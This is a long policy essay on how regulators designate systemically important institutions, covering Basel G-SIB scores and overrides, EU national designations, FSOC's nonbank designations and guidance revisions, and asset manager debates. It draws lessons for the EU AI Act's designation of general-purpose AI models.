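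A discount that applies to a whole group of banks every year is in effect a rule, and the Committee would have done better to amend the formula. It may now do so, as Mok (2026), in *EU carve-out halves BNP Paribas’ cross-border G-Sib activity*, reported that a new Basel consultation could make the preferential treatment permanent.

The discount kept BNP Paribas in the lower bucket only until the 2026 list, which puts it back in the 2% bucket (Gandel, 2026, *BNP Paribas moves up global systemic bank list, capital buffer rises*). The Japanese bank MUFG moved down to 1%, and the other 27 banks stayed where they were. BNP Paribas does not have to hold the extra capital until January 2028.

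### What outsiders can see

| List | Disclosed use of judgment | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Home supervisors added two unnamed banks | Up |
| 2016 | One of three reasons given for seven bucket changes | Not disclosed |
| 2022 onwards | Parallel score for banks in the banking union | Down |

The only clear upward overrides came at the start, before the Committee published any scores. The one clear downward override is still in force, and it can only lower a bank's requirement, because treating foreign business as domestic never raises a score. This pattern fits the incentives described above, though three entries are a small sample and there may have been unannounced overrides.

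Outsiders can now check much of the process. The Basel Committee publishes the sample totals, the thresholds, every sampled bank's indicators and a dashboard of scores since 2014, so anyone can calculate a bank's score and compare it with the bank's bucket. A mismatch is probably due to judgment, since data corrections have typically been too small to move a bank to another bucket. The Basel Committee (2014) warned that such mismatches could occur. It also planned for European authorities to have the banking union's G-SIBs publish the figures behind the parallel score, so that outsiders could check that too.

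The reasons for an override are much harder to find. The Committee's disclosure rules cover the 13 indicators but not the ancillary ones, and they do not require the Committee to publish its arguments for an override. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) usually explains each year's changes in a single sentence. Its *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025) attributes that year's bucket changes largely to the banks' own activity and does not mention judgment, although the discount for the banking union still applied. The FSB gave much the same explanation in 2026.

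The public can tell from published scores when supervisors have overridden the result, but not when they have considered an override and rejected it. If a supervisor had argued for adding the bank with 120 points and the others had disagreed, the public would see the same thing as if nobody had raised it.

### Banks that matter to one country

EU countries also designate banks whose failure would mainly damage one national economy. The European Banking Authority, an EU agency that coordinates national supervisors, issued guidelines for this in 2014. The guidelines resemble the Basel method and use ten indicators in four equally weighted categories, but they score each bank by its share of the national banking system. National authorities must designate any bank that scores 350 points or more, though they may set the threshold anywhere between 275 and 425 to suit their banking sector.

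National authorities may use judgment to add a bank that scores below the threshold of 350 points, based on indicators they consider relevant to their own economy. The guidelines rule this out only for banks with 4.5 points or fewer, so a bank with 10 points could qualify. Authorities can't use judgment to leave out a bank above the threshold.

Authorities are given so much freedom partly because the same share means different things in different countries. In a country with ten equal banks, each would score 1,000 and all would qualify, while in a country with forty, each would score 250 and none would qualify even at the lowest permitted threshold. No single figure suits both, so authorities in countries with many banks have to rely more on judgment.

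Discretion makes decisions less consistent. In December 2020 the European Banking Authority reported that countries required very different amounts of extra capital from banks with similar scores, and recommended a common minimum method for setting those amounts. The guidelines had standardised the scoring but let national authorities decide how much extra capital to require for a given score. Under the AI Act a single authority designates models for the whole EU, so inconsistency between countries is not a concern. The Commission could still treat similar models differently from one year to the next, and this would be difficult to show without scores.

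### A constrained override for AI models

A Basel-style override needs a score to depart from. The closest equivalent for AI models is the capability test that Hobbhahn and colleagues proposed, on which Mistral Large fell 0.05 short of the illustrative cut-off. If the Commission adopted such a test, officials who wanted to designate that model would have to state the gap and give evidence of something the benchmarks had missed. The evidence might show that the model is unusually skilled with laboratory software, or that so many businesses use it that a fault would spread widely.

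The ban on considering the likelihood of failure would also be useful in AI designation. A developer's good safeguards make harm less likely, but they do not justify leaving its model out of the category, because the obligations exist to ensure it keeps those safeguards. The ban would also stop officials from designating a weak model because they distrust its developer.

A Basel supervisor has to convince its peers, but under the AI Act the Commission has no peers to review its proposals. The scientific panel could do part of that job by giving a written opinion on each proposed departure from the score. The different standards of proof would carry over naturally. The Commission would need stronger evidence to exempt a European company's model that scores above the cut-off, or to designate a foreign company's model that scores below it. It could publish the score next to the classification,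 so that every departure was visible even if some of the evidence remained secret.

At present none of this is possible, because Annex XIII lists seven criteria but does not combine them into a total score. Nobody can measure how far a model falls short, so nobody can tell whether a designation is a small or large correction, or whether the Commission uses its judgment only in exceptional cases. A model's distance from the compute threshold cannot replace a total score, as the comparison of DeepSeek-V3 with Llama 3.1 405B showed.

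A composite score would be harder to build for models than for banks. Bank indicators are all amounts of money, so the Committee can turn each into a share of a world total. There is no world total for the kinds of input a model accepts, and developers below the compute threshold don't have to report their figures to the Commission.

Arbitrary weights need not be a serious obstacle. The Basel Committee gave its five categories of indicators equal weight, and admitted that the indicators were only proxies for the damage a bank's failure would do. When one category distorted the results, the Committee added a cap. The Commission could begin with equal weights for capability and reach, publish the results and make corrections later.

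The Commission could not copy the Basel timetable. The November 2025 list of global banks used data from the end of 2024, and any resulting increase in capital requirements applies from January 2027, two years after the date of the data. The delay is tolerable for banks because the list has contained the same 29 since 2023. Few AI models stay near the frontier for two years, so the Commission would have to score a model within weeks of its release.

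Companies would also learn to manage their scores. Some banks shrink parts of their business shortly before the reporting date, and in 2024 the Committee proposed using averages over the year to stop this. A developer could release a model that scores just below the cut-off and improve it afterwards, so the Commission would have to rescore the model after each major update.

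## Designation wholly by judgment: the US Financial Stability Oversight Council

Supervisors who override a bank's Basel score have to explain why, but the US Congress set no numeric standard for designating large financial companies that are not banks. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, its main response to the financial crisis, automatically treated banking companies with more than $50 billion in assets as systemically important, according to the House Financial Services Committee. Congress has since raised that figure to $250 billion. Insurers, consumer lenders and other nonbank companies face comparable supervision only if the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) decides, one company at a time, that they should.

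Congress had in mind American International Group (AIG), an insurer that had sold guarantees on mortgage securities through a subsidiary that state insurance regulators had no authority over. The government committed up to $182 billion to rescue it in 2008 and 2009. A size threshold would have caught AIG, but also many companies that pose little danger. An insurer's assets may back promises that fall due over decades, while a finance company of the same size may have to refinance much of its debt every month.

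### What section 113 requires

Section 113 of the Act, which PolicyRisk's *Authority to Require Supervision and Regulation of Certain Nonbank Financial Companies* reproduces, gives the council two grounds for designating a company. One is that "material financial distress" at the company could threaten US financial stability. The other is that the nature, size, concentration or connections of the company's activities could threaten it even if the company is healthy. Either way, the council needs to show only that the company "could" pose a threat, and the Act doesn't define the threat.

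The council must consider ten factors, including the company's leverage (how much it relies on borrowed money), its dealings with other large financial firms, its importance as a source of credit, its reliance on short-term funding and how closely other agencies already regulate it. It may add any other risk-related factor it thinks appropriate. The factors have no assigned weights, as in Annex XIII of the AI Act.

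The vote constrains the council more than the list does. A designation needs the votes of two-thirds of the voting members then serving, including the Treasury Secretary, who chairs the council. The ten voting members are the heads of nine federal agencies and an independent insurance expert. When every seat is filled, a designation takes seven votes, so four members or the Secretary alone can block it. Ending a designation takes the same majority, so a company can stay designated even after most of the council has come to oppose the designation.

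A company that the council proposes to designate must receive a written explanation, may ask for a hearing within 30 days, and may sue within 30 days of the final decision. The court can order the council to withdraw the designation only if it was "arbitrary and capricious", which means the judge reviews whether the council reasoned properly and does not decide the question afresh. Only a designated company can bring this kind of case, so nobody can use it to challenge a decision not to designate.

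The council must also review every designation at least once a year and withdraw it if the company no longer meets the standard. In an emergency it can skip the hearing by the same two-thirds vote, but it must notify the company within 24 hours and give it a hearing afterwards.

Designation places the company under Federal Reserve supervision, with stricter standards than those for ordinary firms. If a company poses a grave threat, the council can also require it to limit its debt to 15 times its equity, according to PolicyRisk.

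### The 2012 screening numbers and review stages

The council issued its first guidance in April 2012. It had estimated that fewer than 50 companies would pass its numerical screen, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *FSOC Poised to Begin Nonbank SIFI Designations Following Release of Final Rule*. (SIFI, for "systemically important financial institution", is the usual label for a designated company.) To pass, a company needed at least $50 billion in assets and had to reach one of five other figures:

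| Measure | Level |
|---|---|
| Credit default swaps (contracts that pay out on a default) written by others on the company's debt | $30 billion |
| Derivative liabilities | $3.5 billion |
| Total debt | $20 billion |
| Assets relative to equity | 15 to 1 |
| Debt due within a year, relative to assets | 10% |

The council used these numbers only to decide which companies to look at first. A company above them could still avoid designation, and the council reserved the right to examine one below them, as Mondaq's *Systemically Important Nonbank Financial Institutions* explains. It had in mind companies that disclosed too little to be measured, which is also a likely problem with AI developers. The council refused to tie the dollar figures to inflation or economic growth because an index might stop tracking the actual risk. Instead, it promised to review them at least every five years.

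In the second stage, staff assessed the companies flagged by the screen, mostly from public and regulatory information. The guidance grouped the statutory considerations into six categories. Size, interconnectedness and substitutability show how far the damage from a failure would spread. Leverage, liquidity risk and existing regulatory scrutiny show how vulnerable the company is. *A SIFI in Three Easy Steps* (Tarbert, Mayer and Cephas, 2012) describes how the council would apply this framework to both statutory grounds.

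In the third stage, the council notified the company and asked it for information. Companies wanted to be notified earlier, and to know the weight of each factor and how long the review would take. The council refused all three requests in 2012, because the companies were too diverse for a common timetable or fixed weights. It also decided not to name companies under review, in case investors misread the announcement.

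The rule set no limit on how long the council could spend gathering evidence. Once the council declared its evidence complete, it had 180 days to propose a designation or it would have to start the process again. Allowing for a hearing, the final decision could come up to 300 days after the evidence was complete. MetLife entered the third stage in July 2013 and learned the final decision 17 months later, in December 2014.

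The U.S. Treasury defended the 2012 rule, saying it gave companies clarity about the key factors without hindering the flexibility needed for effective evaluation. Companies learned which factors the council would consider, but not what level of any factor would lead to designation.

### Four designations and the arguments against them

| Company | Designated | Votes for and against | Designation ended |
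|---|---|---|---|
| AIG | July 2013 | No votes against | September 2017, by the council, 6 to 3 |
| GE Capital | July 2013 | No votes against | June 2016, by the council, no votes against |
| Prudential Financial | September 2013 | 7 to 2 | October 2018, by the council, no votes against |
| MetLife | December 2014 | 9 to 1 | March 2016, by a court |

The council relied on the first ground, financial distress, in all four cases. It looked for ways a failing company would pass its losses on. Other firms might lose money the company owed them, the company might have to sell assets so quickly that prices fell for everyone, or its customers might be unable to find the same service elsewhere.

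GE Capital, General Electric's finance arm, fitted this reasoning well. It lent to businesses and households and funded part of that lending with commercial paper, short-term debt that investors can decline to renew within weeks. Money market funds, which savers treat almost like bank accounts, held much of the paper. If GE Capital had failed, the funds could have suffered losses and their customers could have rushed to withdraw, as happened when the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008. GE Capital would also have had to sell assets in a falling market.

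The theory was more disputed for the insurers. The council feared that customers of a troubled life insurer would all cash in their policies at once and force it to sell bonds quickly. Roy Woodall, the council's independent insurance expert, voted against designating Prudential and MetLife. He argued that the council's scenarios contradicted how insurance works. Many policies charge a penalty for early withdrawal, state regulators can suspend withdrawals, and state guarantee funds protect policyholders up to a limit. Edward DeMarco, who then headed the agency that oversees the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, also voted against designating Prudential.

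The member who knew most about insurance was in the minority on this question, and the other members were mainly experts on banking and markets. A supermajority rule gives no extra weight to the vote of the member whose field is at issue.

Later research suggests that Woodall was only partly right. Foley-Fisher, Narajabad and Verani, economists at the Federal Reserve, studied an $18 billion run on US life insurers in the summer of 2007 and attributed at least 40% of it to investors who withdrew because they expected others to do so. Life insurers can therefore suffer runs, but the investors in this one were institutions holding special short-term securities, not households cashing in their policies. The run was also very small compared with the roughly $900 billion in assets MetLife had when the council designated it.

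### The court's objections to the MetLife designation

In December 2014, Dodd Frank Update reported the vote to designate MetLife, the country's largest life insurer. MetLife was the only one of the four companies to sue. In March 2016 Rosemary Collyer, a federal judge in Washington, struck down the designation for three reasons.

First, the council had not assessed how likely MetLife was to become distressed. It argued that the Act told it to assume distress and ask what would follow. But three of the six categories in its own guidance were meant to assess a company's vulnerability. The judge found that the council had abandoned that approach without admitting it or explaining why.

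She also objected that the council had assumed serious losses for MetLife's business partners without estimating them, even though collateral would have covered some. Finally, she faulted the council for refusing to consider what designation would cost MetLife. A year earlier, the Supreme Court had ruled in a case about power plants that regulators who must decide whether a rule is "appropriate" have to consider its cost.

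The first of these objections matters most for other authorities. FSOC's guidance was not a binding rule, and the council could have changed it with an explanation. The judge held the council to the guidance because the council had told companies to expect one method and then used another. Kydland and Prescott's argument for committing in advance depends on someone who can enforce the commitment. Here a court enforced one the council had written for itself.

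The government appealed but dropped the case in January 2018, under a new administration. No higher court ruled on the judge's reasoning, so there is some doubt about whether a future council must estimate costs or the probability of failure.

### How the other three companies were released

GE Capital lost its designation by changing its business. In April 2015 General Electric announced that it would sell most of its finance arm and said it wanted to shed the designation. By the time the council rescinded the designation in June 2016, GE Capital had cut its assets by more than half, moved away from short-term funding and given up its US banks, so the reasons for designating it no longer applied.

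AIG's release in September 2017 was less clear-cut. AIG had also shrunk and reduced its derivatives, but the council relied partly on new analysis of how policyholders would behave. Members voted six to three in favour, exactly two-thirds. The three against were agency heads appointed by President Obama, but Janet Yellen, whom he had also appointed, voted for release as chair of the Federal Reserve.

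Prudential's total assets rose from about $709 billion at the end of 2012 to about $832 billion at the end of 2017, partly because markets rose and it managed more money for customers. The council released it in October 2018, again citing further analysis of policyholders as well as the work of state regulators. Kress (2018), a legal scholar, argued in *The Last SIFI* that the decision was unwise and illegal. Releasing a larger version of the same company is hard to justify under the council's 2013 reasoning, so it seems more likely that the council no longer believed its original theory.

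Designation also had limited effect on the insurers. The Federal Reserve supervised AIG for four years and Prudential for five, and sent examiners to both, but it never completed the special capital and risk rules it had proposed for them. The companies therefore never faced most of the requirements that designation was meant to impose.

### Three versions of the guidance

The council has rewritten its guidance twice, in 2019 and 2023. The main disagreements have been about whether to assess how likely a company is to fail, whether to compare costs with benefits, and whether to regulate risky activities across the whole market before designating individual companies.

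| | 2012 | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of distress | Council assumed distress; the court held that the guidance required it to assess vulnerability | Council assesses it | Council does not assess it |
| Costs and benefits | No analysis | Designation only if the benefits justify the costs | No analysis |
| Activities before companies | No order of priority | Activities first | No order of priority |
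| Harm that counts as a threat | "Significant" damage to the economy | "Severe" damage to the economy | Events that could "substantially impair" the financial system's support for economic activity |

In its 2019 guidance, the council accepted much of the criticism in the MetLife case. According to Sullivan & Cromwell (2020), the council adopted the guidance unanimously on 4 December 2019 to improve the "analytical rigor and transparency" of the designation process. It also dropped the numerical screen. The council expected to designate companies only in rare cases, for example when no existing agency had authority over the risky activity.

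The case for starting with activities is that risks often come from practices that many companies share. If ten companies use the same fragile funding and the council designates only the largest, some of the business may move to the other nine. But the council usually can't regulate an activity directly. It can recommend stricter rules to the agency in charge, which may refuse.

In 2023 the council reversed all three changes. Sullivan & Cromwell (2023) reports that all ten voting members supported the new version, which let the council choose whichever tool suited the risk. The council did not bring back the screening numbers, so since 2019 companies have had no published figure for judging whether they might come under review.

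The council voted unanimously in opposite directions within four years, and Jerome Powell, as chair of the Federal Reserve, was a member for both votes. The reversal suggests that most members defer to the Treasury's current view on how to use the designation power, so the council's unanimity is weaker evidence than usual that experts have settled a question.

Some things improved from one version to the next. In February 2015 the council agreed to notify companies earlier, which it had refused to do in 2012, and the 2019 and 2023 versions kept the idea of early contact. The council has been much more consistent in how it deals with companies than in how it assesses them.

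### One company under each version

Suppose a finance company has $300 billion in assets and $30 billion in equity. It funds itself partly with $60 billion of commercial paper, most of it held by money market funds. In any year it has a 1% chance of failing, and a failure would cost the rest of the economy $200 billion. Federal Reserve supervision would halve that chance but cost $1.2 billion a year, counting the company's expenses and the higher price of credit for its borrowers.

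Under the 2012 guidance, the company easily meets the screening thresholds. Its assets are six times the minimum, and its short-term debt is 20% of its assets, twice the required level. The council assumes that the company fails in a weak economy, traces the losses to the money market funds and designates it. Even if a judge required an assessment of vulnerability, the company's heavy short-term funding would provide much of the evidence.

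Under the 2019 guidance, the council would first ask the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates money market funds, to deal with the problem. If that didn't work, it would compare benefits and costs. Supervision lowers the chance of failure by half a percentage point, so its expected benefit is 0.005 × $200 billion = $1 billion a year. This is less than the $1.2 billion cost, so the council wouldn't designate the company. It might also doubt that $200 billion, less than 1% of annual US output, amounts to "severe" damage.

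Under the 2023 guidance, the council asks only whether a company's distress could substantially impair the financial system. A run on money market funds would probably qualify as such impairment, so the council could designate a company at once if its distress could cause one.

The result under the 2019 guidance depends on the company's yearly chance of failure, which nobody can measure well. If that chance were 1.5% instead of 1%, supervision would be worth $1.5 billion and the council would designate the company. Large nonbank failures are too rare for any historical record to distinguish the two probabilities. Market signals may not help much either, as AIG kept a credit rating in the AA range until the day before its rescue.

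The calculation is still useful, because without it the council could designate a company that was almost certain not to fail and impose very high costs on its customers. The council could sensibly run the calculation with a range of probabilities and designate the company if the benefits exceeded the costs across most of that range. But a council that did not want to designate anyone could always use probabilities from the low end.

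### The 2026 proposal

On 11 December 2025 the council's staff presented possible revisions to the guidance, according to RegReport's *Regulators consider revisions to guidance for determining nonbank financial firms* (2025). On 25 March 2026 the council proposed to replace the 2023 guidance and largely restore the 2019 version. The proposal, FSOC's *Authority to Require Supervision and Regulation of Certain Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), would bring back the activities-first approach, the cost-benefit comparison, and the assessment of how likely a company is to fail.

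It is not an exact copy, because the council now clarifies that it would not have to find a failure reasonably likely. It would use the assessment to understand what could cause a failure and how much designation might help. The assessment would assume stress across the financial industry and a weak economy, which should make it harder to dismiss a danger because times are good.

The proposal also adds a step after the preliminary evaluation, in which the council would identify what the company or its regulators could do to remove the threat. The council generally expects them to deal with material risks within 180 days. The proposal would also let the council write to an agency about a risk and ask for a written reply by a set date. This resembles the duty to act or explain that the European Systemic Risk Board can impose, except that the council could not force a reply.

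The council would also start counting burdensome regulation as a possible threat to financial stability, on the ground that weak growth makes the system more fragile. The economic reasoning is arguable, but it gives a council that opposes designation an argument against almost any rule.

The council acknowledges in its proposal that the extra steps may delay action against a threat that designation would have dealt with better, and that repeated changes of approach create uncertainty for markets. It also acknowledges that designating too few companies can mean "a failure to act where probability-weighted harms are substantial". It expects the benefits to outweigh these drawbacks but does not quantify either.

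The Investment Company Institute (ICI), which represents fund managers, praised the proposal. Its *FSOC Moves Toward More Tailored Systemic Risk Framework* (2026) reports that the council voted unanimously to publish it. ICI also supports a Senate bill, the FSOC Improvement Act, that would make the council consider other remedies before designating a company. If Congress passed the bill, a later council could not undo that requirement by issuing new guidance.

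Public comments were due by 14 May, according to Debevoise's *Back to the Future* (2026). U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026) of the July meeting records that staff presented the comments and that the council would "continue to work toward finalizing the guidance". Newsroom America's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026) covers the next meeting, on 29 September, and mentions votes on the budget and the minutes but none on the guidance. The 2023 version therefore appears to have still been in force then, although the council had been planning for months to abandon it.

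Inspectors general from the financial agencies reviewed the 2023 process in CIGFO's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council’s Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (July 2026). The audit covers how the council developed the 2023 guidance and coordinated with its member agencies, but not the proposed revisions. The council had made no designations under that guidance for the audit to examine. It has designated no company for over a decade, according to American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation*.

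### Was the judgment worth having?

GE Capital is the best evidence for the council's supporters. Designation made a risky structure more expensive to keep, and General Electric responded by dismantling it. The council then lifted the designation through its yearly review. It achieved this without writing a rule about how much commercial paper a finance company may issue. Other companies might have avoided such a rule, or it might have hurt harmless ones.

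General Electric had other reasons to sell, which weakens the evidence. Its finance arm had needed government guarantees in 2008, and investors had wanted a simpler industrial company for years. Designation probably sped up a sale that General Electric was already inclined to make. Some of the assets went to less regulated buyers, such as the investment firm Blackstone, so part of the risk may have moved instead of disappearing.

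The power may also affect companies that the council never designates. The legal scholars Schwarcz and Zaring (2017) argued in *Regulation by Threat* that the power's main value is to discourage nonbanks from growing in ways that would attract the council's attention. That benefit is plausible but nearly impossible to measure, and it shrinks once companies stop believing in the threat.

Critics have better evidence about the council's reasoning than about its results. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the process in 2014 and found that the council did not track its evaluations centrally and that its public documents did not always give the full reasons for its conclusions. The GAO also objected that the council had not considered companies under both statutory grounds, so it might miss a company whose activities were dangerous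 even though its finances were sound.

Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee went further in 2017 and accused the council of breaking its own rules and treating similar companies differently. They were political opponents of the council, so their report deserves some caution. But the judge in the MetLife case had independently found that the council departed from its guidance. Outsiders also had little evidence to defend the council's consistency, because it published only a summary of its reasons for each designation and did not name the companies it had examined but decided not to designate.

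The frequent reversals are a more serious problem than the secrecy, because the council could fix the secrecy by publishing more. A company planning ten years ahead can't know which test will apply to it, so it may reasonably delay any costly change until after the next election. That weakens the incentive that worked on GE Capital.

Since March 2019 the council's rules have required public notice and comment before it changes the guidance, although the law does not require this for nonbinding guidance. This requirement covers only the guidance, and in 2023 the council put its definition of a threat to financial stability in a separate document, the analytic framework, which it can withdraw without consulting the public. Comments can also delay a reversal without preventing it, as the votes of 2019 and 2023 showed.

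Congress could have reduced the problem by answering the three disputed questions in the Act. Whether to consider the probability of failure depends on the purpose of designation, which a legislature can decide once for every case. The council would still have had to judge how a particular company's failure would spread, which no formula describes.

### Reading Annex XIII in the light of the council's record

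The AI Act leaves the same questions open for AI models. Annex XIII does not specify whether the Commission should consider how likely a model is to cause harm or only how bad the harm could be. Nor does the Act require the Commission to compare the cost of a designation with its benefit, or to ask first whether a general rule for all providers would work better.

If the Commission designates its first model without answering these questions, it risks a lawsuit like the one MetLife won. The provider could argue that the Commission assumed the worst about its model without estimating the damage, or departed from an approach it took in an earlier decision. Answering the questions in a delegated act would be safest. Parliament and the member states can block such an act, and it is harder to replace than guidelines.

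The Commission could also adopt the council's yearly review, since Article 52 leaves it to the provider to ask for a reassessment. The scientific panel could attach minority opinions to its alerts, so that readers could tell whether the specialists on a particular danger agreed with the majority. On the council, Woodall's published dissent gave MetLife, the court and later councils a clear account of what was wrong with the insurance scenarios.

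## Why asset managers were never designated and insurers no longer are

The US council designated three insurers and a finance company but never an asset manager, a company that invests other people's money for a fee. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which publishes the yearly list of global banks, spent several years on a method for designating large investment funds and their managers, but stopped in 2015 before naming any. The FSB named nine insurers in 2013 and later gave up that list. Both times, officials decided to deal with risks across a whole industry instead of singling out firms.

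### The 2013 study and its critics

The council asked the Office of Financial Research, a research unit in the US Treasury, to help it decide whether asset managers belonged under Federal Reserve supervision. The office's *Asset Management and Financial Stability* (2013) covered a US industry that managed about $53 trillion. Ten firms each managed more than $1 trillion worldwide. BlackRock, the largest, managed $3.8 trillion and had a book value of about $25 billion.

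The office accepted that asset managers differ from banks. A bank owes its depositors a fixed sum whatever happens to its loans, while a manager acts as an agent, so its clients take the gains and losses. But the office still saw ways for trouble to spread. Competing managers may crowd into the same hard-to-sell assets, and a fund that has borrowed may have to sell when prices fall. If one manager gets into difficulty, clients may pull money out of all its funds.

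Withdrawals can also cause more withdrawals. Suppose 100 investors each have $1 million in a bond fund that holds $20 million in cash and $80 million in bonds, and 30 of them withdraw. The fund pays out its cash and raises the other $10 million by quickly selling bonds usually worth $11.1 million at a 10% discount. The 70 investors who stayed now have about $984,000 each, and the fund has no cash left for the next withdrawal. Investors who expect others to withdraw therefore have a reason to withdraw first.

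Peirce and Greene (2013), in *Office of Financial Research Study Titled "Asset Management and Financial Stability"*, criticized the office for not seeking public comments on its study. The Securities and Exchange Commission then sought them. According to the Center for Financial Stability's *SIFMA AMG and IAA Criticize OFR Report on Asset Management* (2013), two trade associations responded with objections to the study. One was the asset management group of SIFMA, the main lobby for US securities firms.

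The study's evidence was open to criticism. Managers did not publicly report on separate accounts, which they run for single clients and which held two-fifths or more of the money. The office did not analyse money market funds, which the council had already studied, and said little about hedge funds, although these two kinds of fund had the clearest record of causing trouble. Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund, nearly collapsed in 1998, and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York organised a rescue by other financial firms. The Reserve Primary Fund, a money market fund, suffered a run in 2008 after losing money on Lehman Brothers' debt. The office's most prominent example of careless reinvestment in securities lending was AIG, an insurer rather than an asset manager.

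In July 2014 the council told its staff to study products and activities across the asset management industry. Its 2019 guidance gave priority to reviewing activities for every kind of company.

### Two proposals from the FSB and IOSCO

In 2011 the G20 asked the FSB for a way to identify systemically important firms that were neither banks nor insurers. The FSB worked with the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the world body for securities regulators. When they presented the first proposal, IOSCO's chair, Greg Medcraft, said the consultation would help regulators understand the "investment funds whose failure pose systemic risks" (FSB 2014).

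The proposals, FSB and IOSCO's *Assessment Methodologies for Identifying Non-Bank Non-Insurer Global Systemically Important Financial Institutions* (2014) and a revised version, FSB and IOSCO's *Assessment Methodologies for Identifying Non-Bank Non-Insurer Global Systemically Important Financial Institutions* (2015), used these thresholds:

| | January 2014 | March 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge funds | $100 billion of investors' money, or a gross exposure somewhere between $400 billion and $600 billion | $400 billion of gross exposure, for all private funds |
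| Other investment funds | $100 billion of investors' money | Either $30 billion with leverage of three times that amount, or $100 billion without it; alternatively, $200 billion in gross assets unless the fund is a minor player in its markets |
| Asset managers | None | $100 billion of the manager's own assets, $1 trillion of clients' assets, or both |

Gross exposure is the sum of all a fund's positions, including the face value of its derivatives. Only the exposure threshold would have caught Long-Term Capital Management, which in 1998 had less than $5 billion of investors' money but derivatives with a face value of more than $1 trillion. The Reserve Primary Fund, with a little over $60 billion in assets and almost no borrowing, would have fallen below every threshold in the table.

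National authorities could have added such a fund by judgment. The thresholds decided only which funds and firms to examine, and authorities could include smaller ones they considered potentially dangerous. The home country's authority would then write a "narrative assessment" of what would happen if the fund or firm failed. An international group would check that countries applied the method consistently, and the FSB and national authorities would make the final decision together.

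The FSB and IOSCO wanted more judgment here than in the scoring of banks because the businesses varied widely and much of the data was missing or confidential. They planned to use the indicators mainly as guidance, without ranking firms on a common scale, so the public would have had no score to compare with the result. The 2015 version called for publishing a summary of the reasons for each designation, but not the reasons for leaving a firm out.

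In 2014 the FSB and IOSCO proposed to designate funds rather than their managers. A fund is a separate legal entity on which the manager's creditors have no claim, and its portfolio creates the exposure to the rest of the system. The IIF, an association of large financial firms, endorsed this choice and warned against assuming that there were any dangerous funds or firms outside banking and insurance. A year later the regulators added managers to the proposal because some do more than invest as agents. A manager may, for example, promise to cover clients' losses when borrowers fail to return securities the clients have lent them.

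SIFMA objected that nobody could sensibly design a method for choosing firms without knowing what regulation they would face. The FSB planned to finish the method first, then decide on the extra obligations, and only then name firms. Companies therefore had good reason to assume the worst about designation, and the FSB could not tell them what it would actually cost.

### The decision to wait

In June 2015 IOSCO's board decided that a review of activities and products should come before further work on designation, according to IOSCO's *Meeting The Challenges Of A New Financial World* (2015). Medcraft said he was not convinced that managers endangered financial stability just because they were large, American Banker reported in *Global Regulators Back Off Shadow Banking Rules*. He told the Australian trade publication Super Review that applying tools designed for banks and insurers would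 be like making "a square peg for a round hole".

On 30 July, the FSB agreed to wait, but it did not say that funds and managers were safe. It promised to finish the method after the review, focusing on risks from individual firms that market-wide rules could not deal with (FSB 2015).

The dispute over asset managers also paused the work on designating finance companies and securities dealers, although the FSB and IOSCO had described the methods for them as near-final. A finance company lends its own money and can fail much as GE Capital might have done, so the argument about agents and clients does not apply to it.

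In January 2017 the FSB's *Policy Recommendations to Address Structural Vulnerabilities from Asset Management Activities* made 14 recommendations on activities in four areas: funds that promise quick withdrawals but hold assets that are slow to sell, borrowing by funds, managers' operational problems in a crisis, and securities lending. The recommendations needed national or regional rules to take effect, according to Clifford Chance's *Addressing Structural Vulnerabilities from Asset Management Activities* (2017). The FSB still planned to return to the question of individual firms, according to JD Supra (2017), but it has never published a final method or named an asset manager.

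### Do losses stay with the clients?

The industry argued that a fund's investors knowingly accept its losses, so a fund can shrink or close without defaulting on anyone. The FSB and IOSCO called this a "shock absorber". They also reported that an average of 291 US mutual funds a year liquidated between 2000 and 2012 and another 296 merged, without any liquidation disturbing the wider market. Clients can move to another manager, often without selling anything, because a separate custodian holds their assets.

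The reply was that a fund that sells quickly can spread losses by pushing down prices, even if it repays every lender. Figures on ordinary closures are weak evidence about this risk, since most of those funds were small and closed in calm markets.

Funds faced a much harder test in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. In two weeks, investors withdrew about 30% of the money in publicly offered institutional prime money market funds, which lend to companies and banks. The economists Falato, Goldstein and Hortaçsu found that the average US corporate bond fund lost about 10% of its assets to withdrawals over February and March. The Federal Reserve set up a facility to buy assets from money market funds through banks and announced that it would buy corporate bonds for the first time.

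In November 2015, *IOSCO and FSB's work on asset management and liquidity* (Medcraft, 2015) reported the FSB's finding that large withdrawals from bond funds might not occur even in adverse conditions. The run in March 2020 showed that this was too optimistic, but it affected hundreds of funds at once, and no large asset manager failed. Designating BlackRock or Vanguard would not have stopped investors from withdrawing from other firms' funds.

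The second test came in Britain in September 2022. Many pension schemes used liability-driven investment (LDI) funds, which buy government bonds, partly with borrowed money, so that the funds' value rises and falls with the cost of future pensions. Suppose clients put £100 million into such a fund and it borrows £200 million to hold £300 million of bonds. If long-term interest rates rise by one percentage point, the price of 20-year bonds might fall by about 20%. The fund loses £60 million, and its clients' stake drops to £40 million. Its bonds are now worth six times that stake, up from three. To get back to three, the fund must either collect £40 million from clients or sell £120 million of bonds. A fund without debt would have lost 20% and would not have needed to sell.

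After the government announced large tax cuts on 23 September, long-term rates rose by more than a percentage point within days. LDI funds sold bonds to meet their lenders' demands for collateral, which pushed prices down further. Starting on 28 September, the Bank of England bought about £19 billion of bonds in just over two weeks. Pooled funds, each shared by many small pension schemes, were in the most trouble because they could not collect cash from their clients fast enough.

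The proposed thresholds would probably have missed the LDI funds, because each was small by global standards. In 2014 the FSB and IOSCO raised a better option, which was to assess together all the funds that one manager runs on the same strategy, since a single fund might be too small to matter. They did not adopt it in 2015. They also considered excluding pension funds from designation because of their long-term outlook. That exclusion would not have covered the LDI funds, but a long-term outlook did not help the pension schemes that had to find cash within days.

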